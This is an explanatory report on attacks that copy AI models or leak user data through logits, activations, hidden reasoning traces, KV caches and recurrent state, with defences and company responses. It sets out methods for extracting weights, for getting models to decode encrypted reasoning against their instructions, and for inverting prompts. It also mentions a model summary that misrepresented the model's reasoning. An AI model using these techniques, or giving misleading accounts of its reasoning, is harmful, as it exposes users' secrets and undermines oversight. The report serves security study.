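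Coarser explanations have a mixed record as a defense. Ben Hmida and colleagues clipped large values, hid some entries and added calibrated noise. These measures reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average by the researchers' measure, but they tested only membership leakage. In the later *MEGEX* experiments, smoothed or averaged gradients still helped the attacker copy the model on two image datasets but worked less well on CIFAR-10.

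If the server draws new noise for each request, an attacker can average it away. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so noise large enough to hide the lender's weight of 1 becomes ten times smaller after 100 requests. Repeating the same noise for the same input doesn't help much here, because the attacker can ask about slightly different applicants, who all have the same gradient in a linear model. Yan and colleagues (2023) altered attribution maps to hinder a copying attack, and the copy's accuracy changed by only 0.49 to 0.65 percentage points.

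Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. A training method $T$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible resulting models,

$$P[T(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}P[T(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, nobody can learn much from the model about whether a particular record was used to train it. The guarantee also covers explanations computed from the model alone, but not those that also draw on private reference data, as some local explanation methods do. It doesn't protect an applicant's details from reconstruction, because the applicant isn't in the training data, and it isn't meant to stop anyone from copying the model. In tests by Liu and colleagues, practical settings reduced membership leakage but could substantially damage both predictions and explanations.

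Explanations can reveal which records were in a model's training data even when its predictions are protected. Liu and colleagues tested their attack against MemGuard, a defence that disguises a model's confidence scores. With four common explanation methods, the attack still ranked members of the training set above non-members about 87% to 88% of the time. It used the attributions, which MemGuard does not alter.

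When a service withholds explanations, attackers can often make their own. Cutpurse does not use the service's explanations. Zhao and colleagues trained a substitute model to produce explanation maps for a target that returned none, and the maps still improved their reconstructions. A company that withholds explanations but still returns detailed scores may therefore deprive its customers of something useful without stopping someone determined to copy its model.

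### What users lose

When a company cuts back explanations, the people who lose most are those who received a bad decision and want to know what to do about it. Aïvodji and colleagues show a counterfactual for a 33-year-old woman whom their model placed in the lower income group. It suggests a doctorate and capital gains of $33,703. Few people could act on that, which is why many systems offer several different suggestions. But in the same experiments, attackers could copy the model more faithfully when each query returned more counterfactuals. Stronger settings for closeness and variety, which make recourse more practical, also helped them. Privacy measures can hinder recourse too. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that differentially private training can move the decision boundary and make the suggested changes harder to achieve.

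Shokri and colleagues raise a different objection to explanations that look safe. LIME and SmoothGrad test the model on altered inputs that may look nothing like real data, which may be why they revealed so little about whether a record was in the training data. If a model has memorised people's records, an accurate explanation should reflect that, so an explanation that hides it protects privacy partly by describing the model inaccurately.

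A company's interest in secrecy should also count for less than an applicant's privacy. Aïvodji and colleagues read the EU's data-protection regulation as requiring explanations for automated decisions that significantly affect people, and where that duty exists, a company can't simply switch explanations off. The security case for switching off LIME and SHAP on tabular data is weak anyway, because the Cutpurse attacker did well without them. The case against publishing raw gradients is much stronger, and few applicants would miss them.

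An applicant usually needs an explanation of one real decision, while the copying attacks rely on hundreds or thousands of explanations about invented or sampled people. A lender could give a few rounded counterfactuals to each person it has assessed, refuse to explain hypothetical cases, and keep all stored explanations confidential. Someone with many false identities could still collect explanations, but each identity would need a plausible application, which would take far more work than sending another automated query.

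## How scores, activations and hidden reasoning help a rival copy a language model

A rival trying to copy a language model may be able to get the scores behind each token from a programming interface, activations from a research service, or the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Scores and activations can be used to recover some of the model's weights. The reasoning helps the rival train a different model to behave similarly, and can teach that model more than the answers do. Language models seldom return feature importances or counterfactuals, which help attackers copy a lender's classifier.

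### What a list of scores reveals

The logits $z$ are the product of a matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model's final vector $h$, which has $d$ entries:

$$z=Wh.$$

Vocabularies are much larger than $d$. LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, computes 32,000 logits from a vector of $d = 4{,}096$ numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently.

Suppose somebody collects the complete lists of logits for $n$ prompts and puts them side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$. Then

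$$Q=(z_1\;\cdots\;z_n)=W(h_1\;\cdots\;h_n)=WH.$$

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Since $H$ has only $d$ rows, the rank of $Q$ can't exceed $d$. It equals $d$ if the prompts produce varied enough vectors and the columns of $W$ are independent, which is nearly always the case in large models. Anyone with slightly more than $d$ complete lists can therefore find the width of the hidden layer by counting the independent columns of $Q$.

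A model with four tokens and a hidden width of two is small enough to check by hand. Let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A prompt with the final vector $(1,2)$ produces the logits $(1,2,3,0)$, and one with $(3,1)$ produces $(3,1,4,5)$. A third prompt with $(5,0)$ produces $(5,0,5,10)$, which is twice the second list minus the first. Every other list is also a combination of the first two, so an attacker who sees only logits can tell that the width is two.

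The same two lists nearly give the matrix itself. Side by side, they form

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\\3&4\\0&5\end{pmatrix}=W\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The attacker has $W$ multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix, and more prompts won't help to remove it. For any invertible $G$,

$$(WG)(G^{-1}h)=Wh,$$

so a model with the matrix $WG$ and correspondingly altered hidden vectors would give exactly the same scores. The attacker does learn how the rows relate to each other. In both $W$ and $Q$, the third row is the sum of the first two, so the third token's logit is always the sum of the first two logits. Of the eight numbers in $W$, four remain unknown.

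*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this algebra to attack commercial models. The researchers first tested the attack on six open models whose width they could look up, and for five of them the estimate was within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, but the model turned out to use only 757 dimensions effectively. Tiny rounding errors make every list look slightly independent, so the count is less clear than in the toy case. The researchers therefore looked for the point where the independent components suddenly become very small.

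Commercial interfaces returned the log-probabilities of only a few leading tokens. Many also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens to make a model prefer or avoid certain words. An attacker could use both features to reconstruct the full list of logits over many requests. OpenAI permitted tests on five models that it offered in January 2024, and confirmed the widths that the researchers found.

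| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering $W$, up to an invertible matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Unpublished at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Unpublished at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

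For ada and babbage, the recovered matrices differed from the real ones by less than 0.0007 per entry (root mean square) after the researchers allowed for the unknown matrix. They did not extract the other three matrices, to protect the weights.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to these results, to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues don't say exactly what the companies changed, but they list possible defenses. A company can remove logit bias, or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, which keeps some of its uses. It can refuse requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, since having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. It can also add noise to the scores, though this makes them less useful to honest customers. Hiding the log-probabilities alone isn't enough, because versions of the attack worked with only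 logit bias and the chosen token.

The practical damage was small. A model's width gives a clue to its total size, which companies often keep secret, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate use for the stolen layer. They also saw no obvious way to extract the layer before it, because of the model's nonlinear steps. For LLaMA 7B, $W$ has about 131 million entries, roughly 2% of the model.

An attacker might improve the attack by exploiting the rounding of weights. Companies often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, so each weight can take only a limited set of values. Of all the matrices $WG$ that fit the scores, perhaps only the true one has entries that are all allowed values. Finding it is computationally very hard in general, although particular cases may be easier.

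### Recovering a layer from its inputs and outputs

The unknown matrix remains because the attacker sees the outputs of the last layer but not its inputs. An interface that returned activations from both sides of a layer would remove this obstacle. Take a linear map inside the model that turns a vector of $d$ numbers into another of $d$ numbers by multiplying it by a matrix $B$. If $X$ contains $d$ input vectors as its columns and $Y$ the matching outputs, then $Y=BX$. If the inputs are independent,

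$$B=YX^{-1}.$$

With $d=2$, suppose the input $(1,1)$ gives $(3,3)$ and the input $(1,2)$ gives $(4,6)$. Then

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\3&6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pairs determine the map completely. If the map also adds a constant vector, the attacker needs one more pair. A model produces a new pair for every token, so a document of a few thousand tokens could in principle supply enough pairs for a map as wide as the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B.

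This algebra describes a hypothetical interface and doesn't show that anyone could copy a large model this way in practice. Carlini and colleagues credit a related idea to Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2021), who considered a company that had put a private final layer on top of a public model. An attacker could run the public model to get the inputs to the private layer, then use the layer's outputs to recover it. The same reasoning applies to any product that combines open weights with a small private addition.

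Most of a transformer is harder to recover, because a whole layer is not a linear map. Its MLP, for example, applies a nonlinear function between two linear maps. If that function sets negative numbers to zero, inputs of $-1$ and $-5$ both give 0, so the output doesn't show which one went in. An attacker who sees only the residual stream before and after a layer can't solve for its weights with one matrix inversion. They could train an approximate copy of the layer on the recorded inputs and outputs, but it might fail on inputs unlike the recorded ones.

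The risk therefore depends on where the interface takes its measurements. If it returns the values on both sides of each linear map inside the layer, the attacker can recover the maps one at a time. Letting users set activations is also riskier than letting them only read activations. Someone who can set the first entry of the input to 1 and the rest to 0 can read off the first column of $B$ directly, much as the lender's customers could find a weight by changing one input.

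Rounding matters more when the inputs are similar. If the two inputs above were $(1,1)$ and $(1,1.01)$, an error of 0.01 in a single output could change the estimated weights by about 1. Real activations tend to vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so an attacker would want many more than $d$ pairs and would look for the matrix that best fits them all. Averaging over many pairs reduces random rounding errors, but it can't recover weights for a direction in which the inputs have no component.

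Access to one layer also reveals only that layer. Knowing a model's twentieth layer exactly, for example, isn't enough to determine its nineteenth. But if a research interface exposed every map in every layer, a patient user could rebuild the model without downloading the weights file.

That user would have to export a lot of data. A square map of width $d$ has $d^2$ weights, while the $d$ pairs contain $2d^2$ numbers. For a width of 3,584 and four bytes per number, that is about 100 megabytes for one map. Limits on exported data can therefore be effective against this attack, provided they apply to the total that one person or group exports over time.

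### Why companies hide a model's reasoning

A rival doesn't need the original weights if it can train its own model to do the same work. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

Many recent models write a long working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is especially useful for distillation. Language models learn by predicting the next token, so a student model can learn from every step in it. For the question $17\times24$, the answer alone gives the student only "408". The working also shows that $17\times20=340$, that $17\times4=68$ and that the two add up to 408, and a student trained on it can use the same steps for $18\times23$.

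Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer return a model's full reasoning in readable form, and show at most a summary. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) attributes this partly to the companies' fear of distillation and partly to their wish to withhold private or harmful information that a model considers but leaves out of its answer. In one example, a model asked about cars that are easy to steal gave a harmless answer about what manufacturers should improve, but its hidden reasoning had gone through the weaknesses that thieves use.

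Hiding a model's reasoning text only partly protects its abilities. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) generated artificial reasoning text from the answers and summaries that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini shows its customers, and trained small open models on it. Llama 3.1 8B solved 52.4% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition questions, after this training, compared with 16.4% after training on the answers and summaries themselves.

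That gap probably overstates how much ability the student gained, because training on answers can make a model worse. Another student, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 71.2% on the same test before this training and 61.0% after an experiment trained it on answers from the open model DeepSeek-R1. With GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, Panfilov and colleagues report Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen as 68.4% with answers only and 76.0% with artificial working. The second result is less than five points above Qwen's original score. Qwen also seems to have had earlier training aimed at MATH500, which left less to gain.

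A test on physics, chemistry and mathematics questions gives better evidence that Qwen gained something from the teacher, GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen scored 31.6% with artificial working based on GPT-5.4 mini's answers, compared with 19.7% with working from the weak open model that had helped to train the generator.

The artificial text doesn't have to match the real text to be useful. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on DeepSeek-R1, which shows its reasoning, the reasoning they built with the weak model shared only about half its words with the original by a standard measure of overlap. In some cases students learned more from the artificial reasoning than from the real reasoning, which contains false starts and dead ends. The real text may still be much more useful to a rival training a large model, but these experiments didn't test that because their students had only 7 or 8 billion weights.

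### How researchers recovered hidden reasoning

The companies that hide a model's reasoning often still send it to customers in encrypted form. Many programs that use a language model send the whole conversation back with each request, so that the company doesn't have to store it. Including the encrypted block lets the model continue from its earlier reasoning. The customer keeps the block and returns it, but isn't supposed to be able to read it.

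Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, examined these blocks of encrypted reasoning over a weekend in May 2026. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), he reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted blocks from other conversations and even other customers' accounts, which suggested that each company used a single key for all customers. Once, a social security number from the reasoning in one account appeared in an answer in another. But the models mostly followed instructions not to reveal what was in the blocks, and Green considered the finding modest.

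Panfilov and colleagues took the idea much further, with an attack that needed only ordinary customer access and worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies had generally not tied the encrypted text firmly to the customer, conversation and model it came from, so the researchers could get a less protected model from the same company to read many of the blocks and reveal their contents. Anthropic's Fable 5 was a partial exception, because the other Claude models in the test couldn't use its blocks. The researchers estimated that decoding 10,000 long texts would cost about $720, not counting the cost of producing them.

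The researchers had no original reasoning text to compare with what they recovered. On 120 programming problems, the length of the recovered text closely matched the number of reasoning tokens that the companies reported. This makes large omissions unlikely but doesn't show that the words are right.

The privacy results are a better check. The researchers collected 6,708 records of AI agents at work that people had published on GitHub and Hugging Face, and decoded 315,320 blocks from them. They report finding 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that give software access to paid services. Some came from artificial test data, including a complete invented identity with a passport and payment card. But records from real users contained 62 service keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys.

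In a separate count, the researchers found 704 sensitive items in the reasoning from real sessions, and 64 of them appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. The other 640 did appear there, which is good evidence that the recovered text was largely genuine, because the decoding method works from the encrypted block. The 64 are the most worrying for users and the hardest to verify. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier conversations, and others may be secrets that a user deleted from the visible text before publishing it.

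About 0.3% of the blocks contained anything sensitive, but 4.9% of the sessions had at least one such block. A language model did the labelling, so the exact counts are uncertain, and the paper's totals aren't fully consistent with each other. A common cause was a user's request to clean up a conversation before sharing it. The model's hidden reasoning listed the secrets to remove, and the user then unknowingly published that list.

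### How the companies responded

Green had reported his findings to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce them. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might change its advice to developers, a decision he called reasonable at the time. He recommended stopping blocks from working in other sessions and accounts, even though he couldn't say what harm they might do.

The later study showed the harm much more clearly. Panfilov and colleagues informed the companies before publication, and every company acknowledged the report. By August 2026, the published attacks no longer worked.

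According to Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA*, an Italian news report, an Anthropic spokesman said the company was working on short-term measures. He added that the researchers had not obtained encryption keys, entered Anthropic's infrastructure or taken personal data from its systems. This is consistent with the study, in which the researchers found the personal data in public records and did not need the keys. Google and OpenAI did not comment. Panfilov told the site that some reasoning could still be extracted and that a complete solution would require redesigning the interfaces.

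The most thorough fix in the paper is to keep the reasoning on the company's servers and give the customer only a random reference number. This requires more storage and makes the service more complicated. A company that keeps using encrypted blocks could tie each one to a user, a conversation and the text that came before it, and reject it anywhere else. It could also refuse blocks from a different model. These checks can break useful features, because customers switch between models and shorten long conversations to save money. The paper also suggests watching for repeated use of the same block, cancelling misused blocks, and training the smaller models to refuse requests for hidden reasoning.

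None of these measures makes the text fully secret, since the model itself has to read it. Better encryption also can't hide how long the model spent thinking. Green showed that this alone can reveal a short secret the model was told to protect, because he could make the amount of reasoning depend on the secret.

Old records remain a problem for the people who published them. In the Japanese news report *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意*, Raymond (2026) advises developers to check what they have shared and change any credentials it might contain. For new records, Panfilov and colleagues recommend removing the encrypted blocks before publication if the agent saw anything private.

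One argument for showing users more of the reasoning is that summaries can misrepresent it. In one decoded example, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a competition problem and stated the answer before trying to solve it, but the official summary described an orderly solution. Users who see only the summary can't detect this. Publishing the reasoning of older models would let more people look for such cases, and would help competitors less than publishing the reasoning of the newest models.

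### Accusations of distillation on a large scale

Rivals can also copy a model by training their own on its ordinary answers (distillation), so fixing flaws in encryption is not enough to protect it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, violating Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use from China.

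Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which would be hard to distinguish from a busy customer's use. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts and finding repeated prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. MiniMax supposedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

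Two of the campaigns specifically targeted reasoning. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning. DeepSeek's total is less than 1% of all the exchanges, but it is not trivial, given that Zhang and colleagues trained their small student models on sets of about 10,000 examples.

Anthropic says it has built detectors for these patterns, tightened checks on new accounts and shared technical indicators with other companies. It is also developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. It doesn't report how well any of this works.

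The evidence for the accusations comes largely from Anthropic's own records, though Anthropic says that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Its statement describes this evidence but does not publish the underlying data. Anthropic also had reasons to stress the threat, because it competes with the three firms and used the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Its claim that the firms' rapid progress depends significantly on American models goes much further than its claim that they sent the requests. The sixteen million exchanges show an effort to copy, but they do not measure how much better the resulting models became.

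People also disagree about how much of this is wrong. Lichtenberg (2026), in the business magazine *Fortune*, placed the accusations in a long debate over what separates fraud from normal industry practice. Assodigitale reports that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, regards distillation as an important principle of open-source AI. Using false accounts is easier to condemn than distillation itself, which Anthropic also calls a legitimate method.

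The August study added some indirect evidence. When Panfilov and colleagues started the reasoning of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with a short piece of Claude's hidden text, the rest of its reasoning and its answer became more like Claude's, and sometimes the answer was almost identical. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the research implicated both Kimi and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But the similarity doesn't show where a model got Claude's habits, which could come from Claude's answers on public websites or from training data that somebody else made with Claude.

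The comparison covered 90 questions, according to Assodigitale, and found no such resemblance to Claude in DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek could still have used Claude's outputs, since a company can train on another model's outputs without copying its style. The study doesn't establish that any Chinese company used the flaw in the encrypted blocks. Raymond notes that it also didn't show that stolen reasoning is enough to build a model as good as the best ones.

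### How close each route comes to stolen weights

A rival with logits or activations can recover parts of the original model, while a rival with reasoning gets material for training its own.

| What the rival has | What it can obtain | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Many complete lists of logits | The hidden width, and the last matrix up to an unknown invertible matrix | All the earlier layers |
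| Inputs and outputs of one linear map | That map's weights, almost exactly if the inputs are varied and precise | Every other map, unless the interface exposes those too |
| A large collection of hidden reasoning | A student with similar skills on the tasks in the collection | The original weights, and abilities that the collection doesn't cover |
| The weights | The model itself, to run and change in private | The training data and the knowledge of how to build a successor |

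For a company that wants to catch up in coding, distillation is much more useful than extracting the exact parameters of a model's last matrix, even though it recovers none of the teacher's weights. The last matrix can't generate answers without the layers before it, whereas a good student model can be a commercial product.

A student model is a poor substitute for its teacher if someone wants to study or disable the teacher's safeguards. The student's internal directions differ from the teacher's, so a stolen probe built for the teacher is unlikely to work on the student, and an attack that succeeds on the student may fail on the teacher. The student can still be dangerous. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections. This is plausible, because the rival chooses which answers to collect and has little reason to collect refusals, but Anthropic's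 statement doesn't include a test of the claim.

The routes also differ in how easily a company can close them. The published attacks on logits all need logit bias, so a company can stop them by removing it. A research service can limit how many activations leave its servers. Distillation uses the same answers that paying customers need, so a company can make it slower and more expensive but can't prevent it while it sells access.

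## How stored activations reveal what users typed

The activations that could help a rival rebuild part of a model can also reveal what its users typed. Someone who has both the activations and the model's weights can often recover a user's exact words, and someone without the weights can sometimes get close. A developer that saves activations for research may still regard them as technical data, since 3,584 numbers per token look nothing like a message.

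### Why different prompts leave different activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts essentially never produce identical activations in the usual kind of language model, even though a transformer mixes tokens together and rescales its numbers at every layer. In mathematical terms, the map from prompts to activations is injective. If two prompts did produce identical activations, nobody could tell from the activations which one a user had typed.

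The proof compares two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$. Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's weights and $r(s;\theta)$ for the activation vector at the last token of $s$. The function

$$g(\theta)=\|r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

is zero exactly when the weights give both prompts the same vector. A transformer combines additions, multiplications, exponentials and other smooth operations, which makes $g$ a real-analytic function. Functions of this kind are either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. With just two weights, for example, $\theta_1^2-\theta_2$ is zero along a curve, and a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues constructed weights for which $g$ isn't zero, which rules out the first possibility.

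Training starts from random weights, and a random draw has probability zero of landing in a set without volume. "Almost surely" in the theorem means that a collision is conceivable but has probability zero, like a dart hitting an infinitely thin line. Training then moves the weights, so the researchers also proved that gradient descent can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any.

The theorem assumes smooth functions inside the MLPs, random starting weights from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps of limited size. Someone could deliberately build a model in which different prompts produce the same activations, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. Developers usually train large models with more elaborate methods than plain gradient descent, and computers round every number, so the proof doesn't fully cover real systems. It also gives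 no minimum distance between the activation vectors of different prompts, so two vectors could differ only in the twentieth decimal place.

Nikolaou and colleagues searched six existing models for collisions, which they defined as two texts whose last-token vectors are within $10^{-6}$ of each other. They ran 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code through each model, compared about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. For two of the models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. They report that more than 343 billion further comparisons per model found no collisions.

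### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues' method, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from its activations one token at a time, from left to right. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so an attacker who knows the earlier tokens has only one unknown token to find at each step. Searching for the whole prompt at once would mean running every possible prompt through the model and looking for a match, and there are far too many to try.

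Suppose a model's vocabulary consists of the tokens a, b and c, and its activation vectors have two entries. The attacker has stolen the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,3)$ for a prompt of two tokens. With a copy of the model, they can compute what each candidate would produce:

| Candidate | Vector in first position | Vector in second position, after "a" |
|---|---|---|
| a | $(1,0)$ | $(2,1)$ |
| b | $(0,1)$ | $(1,3)$ |
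| c | $(1,1)$ | $(0,2)$ |

Only "a" reproduces the first stolen vector. The attacker then puts "a" in front of each candidate, and only "a b" reproduces the second vector, so that was the prompt.

For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the method needs at most $T|V|$ trials, whereas there are $|V|^T$ possible prompts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials, compared with roughly $10^{94}$ to search all prompts of that length.

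The method uses gradients to try likely candidate tokens first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long. This took an average of 28 seconds per prompt on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. Ten of the prompts were random tokens, so the method doesn't depend on guessing plausible English. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has a larger vocabulary, recovering 10 tokens took about nine minutes. The method again made no mistakes, and it tested only 0.21% of the vocabulary on average.

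At that rate, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would take about 15 hours and cost less than $50, at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. A store of 8 billion tokens, the amount Google DeepMind saved for a single site in Gemma 2 9B, would take one chip around 14,000 years. A thief could easily afford to read one person's conversation, but would have to choose which conversation to target. Faster software would weaken this protection, and so would a decoder that is trained once and then needs little compute to process any number of texts.

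SIPIT needs the activations for every position in the prompt. By the theorem, the last vector alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained decoders to recover text from GPT-2's activations. A decoder given only the last token's vector got 7.8% of tokens right and recovered no complete text, while a similar decoder given a vector for each of 32 tokens recovered 94% of the texts exactly. Storing only one vector per prompt, which is enough for some probes, therefore removes most of the present risk, though a better decoder might recover more.

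### Which words survive, and how the attacker knows

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied where recovery goes wrong by trying to recover the first 10 tokens of web documents from GPT-2's last-layer activations. For each position, their program adjusts an artificial token vector until the model's activations match the stolen ones, then looks for the nearest real tokens. It recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with the standard settings, and 97.5% when they doubled the number of steps and checked five times as many candidates. SIPIT was at least 27 times faster and made no mistakes on the same kind of prompts, so the errors come from the search method, not from missing information.

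Most errors involved common function words, such as "the" or "of", whose vectors lie close to those of many other tokens. Content words were recovered almost perfectly. Errors in function words protect privacy less than errors in content words would, because a reader can easily fill in a missing "of" but not a missing name.

The attacker can also check the recovered prompt without having the original text. They run the recovered prompt through the model and compare the resulting activations with the stolen ones. In Słowikowski and Majewski's tests, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude smaller for correct prompts than for prompts with an error, and it jumped at the first wrong token. The researchers who decoded hidden reasoning from encrypted blocks had no comparable way to confirm their text.

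### What the attacker has to hold

Both of these methods need the model's weights. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng et al., 2025) also considers attackers who don't have the weights. Such an attacker could be an outside auditor who receives activations to look for signs of false statements, or a company that runs the later layers of a model whose early layers run on the user's device.

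Dong and colleagues use the model's weights to search for all the tokens of a prompt at once. They tested this on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, with 479 short prompts. The F1 score in the table measures the overlap between the original and recovered tokens, where 100 means complete overlap.

| Layer of the stolen activations | Prompts recovered exactly | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.6% | 88 |
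| 8 | 48.2% | 83 |
| 16 | 31.7% | 69 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75 |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56 |

The decline in these figures mostly shows that searching for all the tokens together gets harder with depth. It doesn't make deep layers safe to share, because the injectivity theorem holds at every depth, and SIPIT took only slightly longer on GPT-2's last layer than on its first.

The method also works on long texts. From the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, Dong and colleagues recovered a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens with an F1 score of 87. The result wasn't word for word, and in the main Llama 3 tests the method recovered none of the long prompts exactly. In one shorter example, it replaced "friend" with "boyfriend" and inserted fragments of other languages, but a reader could still follow the user's account of a custody dispute. The attack did better on Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, and in the best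 case recovered 64% of the long prompts in a set of programming problems exactly.

An attacker without the weights can train a separate model to reconstruct text from activations, if they can send their own texts to the target model and see the resulting activations. Dong and colleagues trained a small language model, T5, to do this using about 9,500 general prompts. It reached an F1 score of 82 on prompts of around 1,000 tokens, but couldn't meaningfully reconstruct programming prompts, which differed too much from its training examples. Unlike the search that uses the weights, it sometimes left out whole sentences, but its text was still fluent, so a reader might not notice the gaps.

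A translator trained on Llama 3.1 also worked on Llama 3, with an F1 score of 79 on questions about mental health. The two models are closely related, so the result fits the earlier finding that tools often carry over between a model and its descendants. If a company tunes an open model and keeps the final weights secret, outsiders may still be able to read the model's activations.

| Attack | Model access | Activations needed |
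|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Weights up to the chosen layer | Every position at one known layer, with small errors at most |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | All the weights | Every position at the last layer, at full precision |
| Dong and colleagues, with weights | Weights up to the chosen layer | Every position at one known layer, with little noise |
| Dong and colleagues, without weights | Activations for the attacker's own texts | Every position at one known layer, with moderate noise allowed |

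### KV caches

Every server that runs a language model temporarily holds activations, even if the company does no interpretability research. The KV cache contains two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each attention layer. Apart from some rescaling and an adjustment for position, the key is $k=W_K h$, where $h$ is the token's residual stream and $W_K$ is a weight matrix. An attacker can therefore test candidate tokens against the keys in the same way as against the residual stream. Recovering tokens from the first layer is even easier because each key depends only on the token and its position, so the attacker can look it up in a table.

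Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* that Luo and colleagues (2026) recovered users' prompts from caches. A provider holding an unencrypted cache can recover the prompt from a single layer. Fu and colleagues also describe an attack by Wu and colleagues (2025) that needs no access to the cache. Some servers reuse one user's cache when another user's request begins with the same words, and serve such requests sooner. An ordinary customer can therefore guess the beginning of someone's prompt and learn from the order of the answers whether the guess was right. Never sharing caches between customers prevents this attack, but the server then has to repeat more work.

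A company could disguise its stored caches with a secret rotation $R$. Attention uses only the product of a query $q$ and a key, and rotating both leaves it unchanged:

$$(Rq)\cdot(Rk)=q\cdot k.$$

A thief who gets only the rotated keys can't compare them directly with keys computed from candidate text. But an attacker who can store their own prompts and see the rotated keys has matching inputs and outputs of a linear map, and can solve for the rotation $R$ just as a rival could solve for a layer's weights. The company would have to change $R$ often and store it separately from the cache. Rotation also doesn't protect users from the provider, which must know $R$ to use it.

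### Recurrent state

Some recent models replace part of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a block of numbers whose size doesn't grow with the conversation. In simplified form, each token changes the state from $S_{t-1}$ to

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the new information and $\alpha_t$ controls how much of the old survives. If $\alpha_t$ were always 0.99, a token's contribution would still have 37% of its original strength after 100 more tokens. Because every entry mixes many tokens, there is no row for a particular word that the company could delete.

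Fu and colleagues tested what an attacker could learn from a small, low-precision part of this state. In Qwen3.5 2B, they took 8,192 of the state's 4.7 million numbers (0.17%) and reduced each to a whole number from 0 to 8. They trained a classifier on conversations of invented people and tested it on 128 others. In two runs, it identified a private condition, one of four possibilities, for 84% and 89% of them, and a private word for 43% and 34%. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

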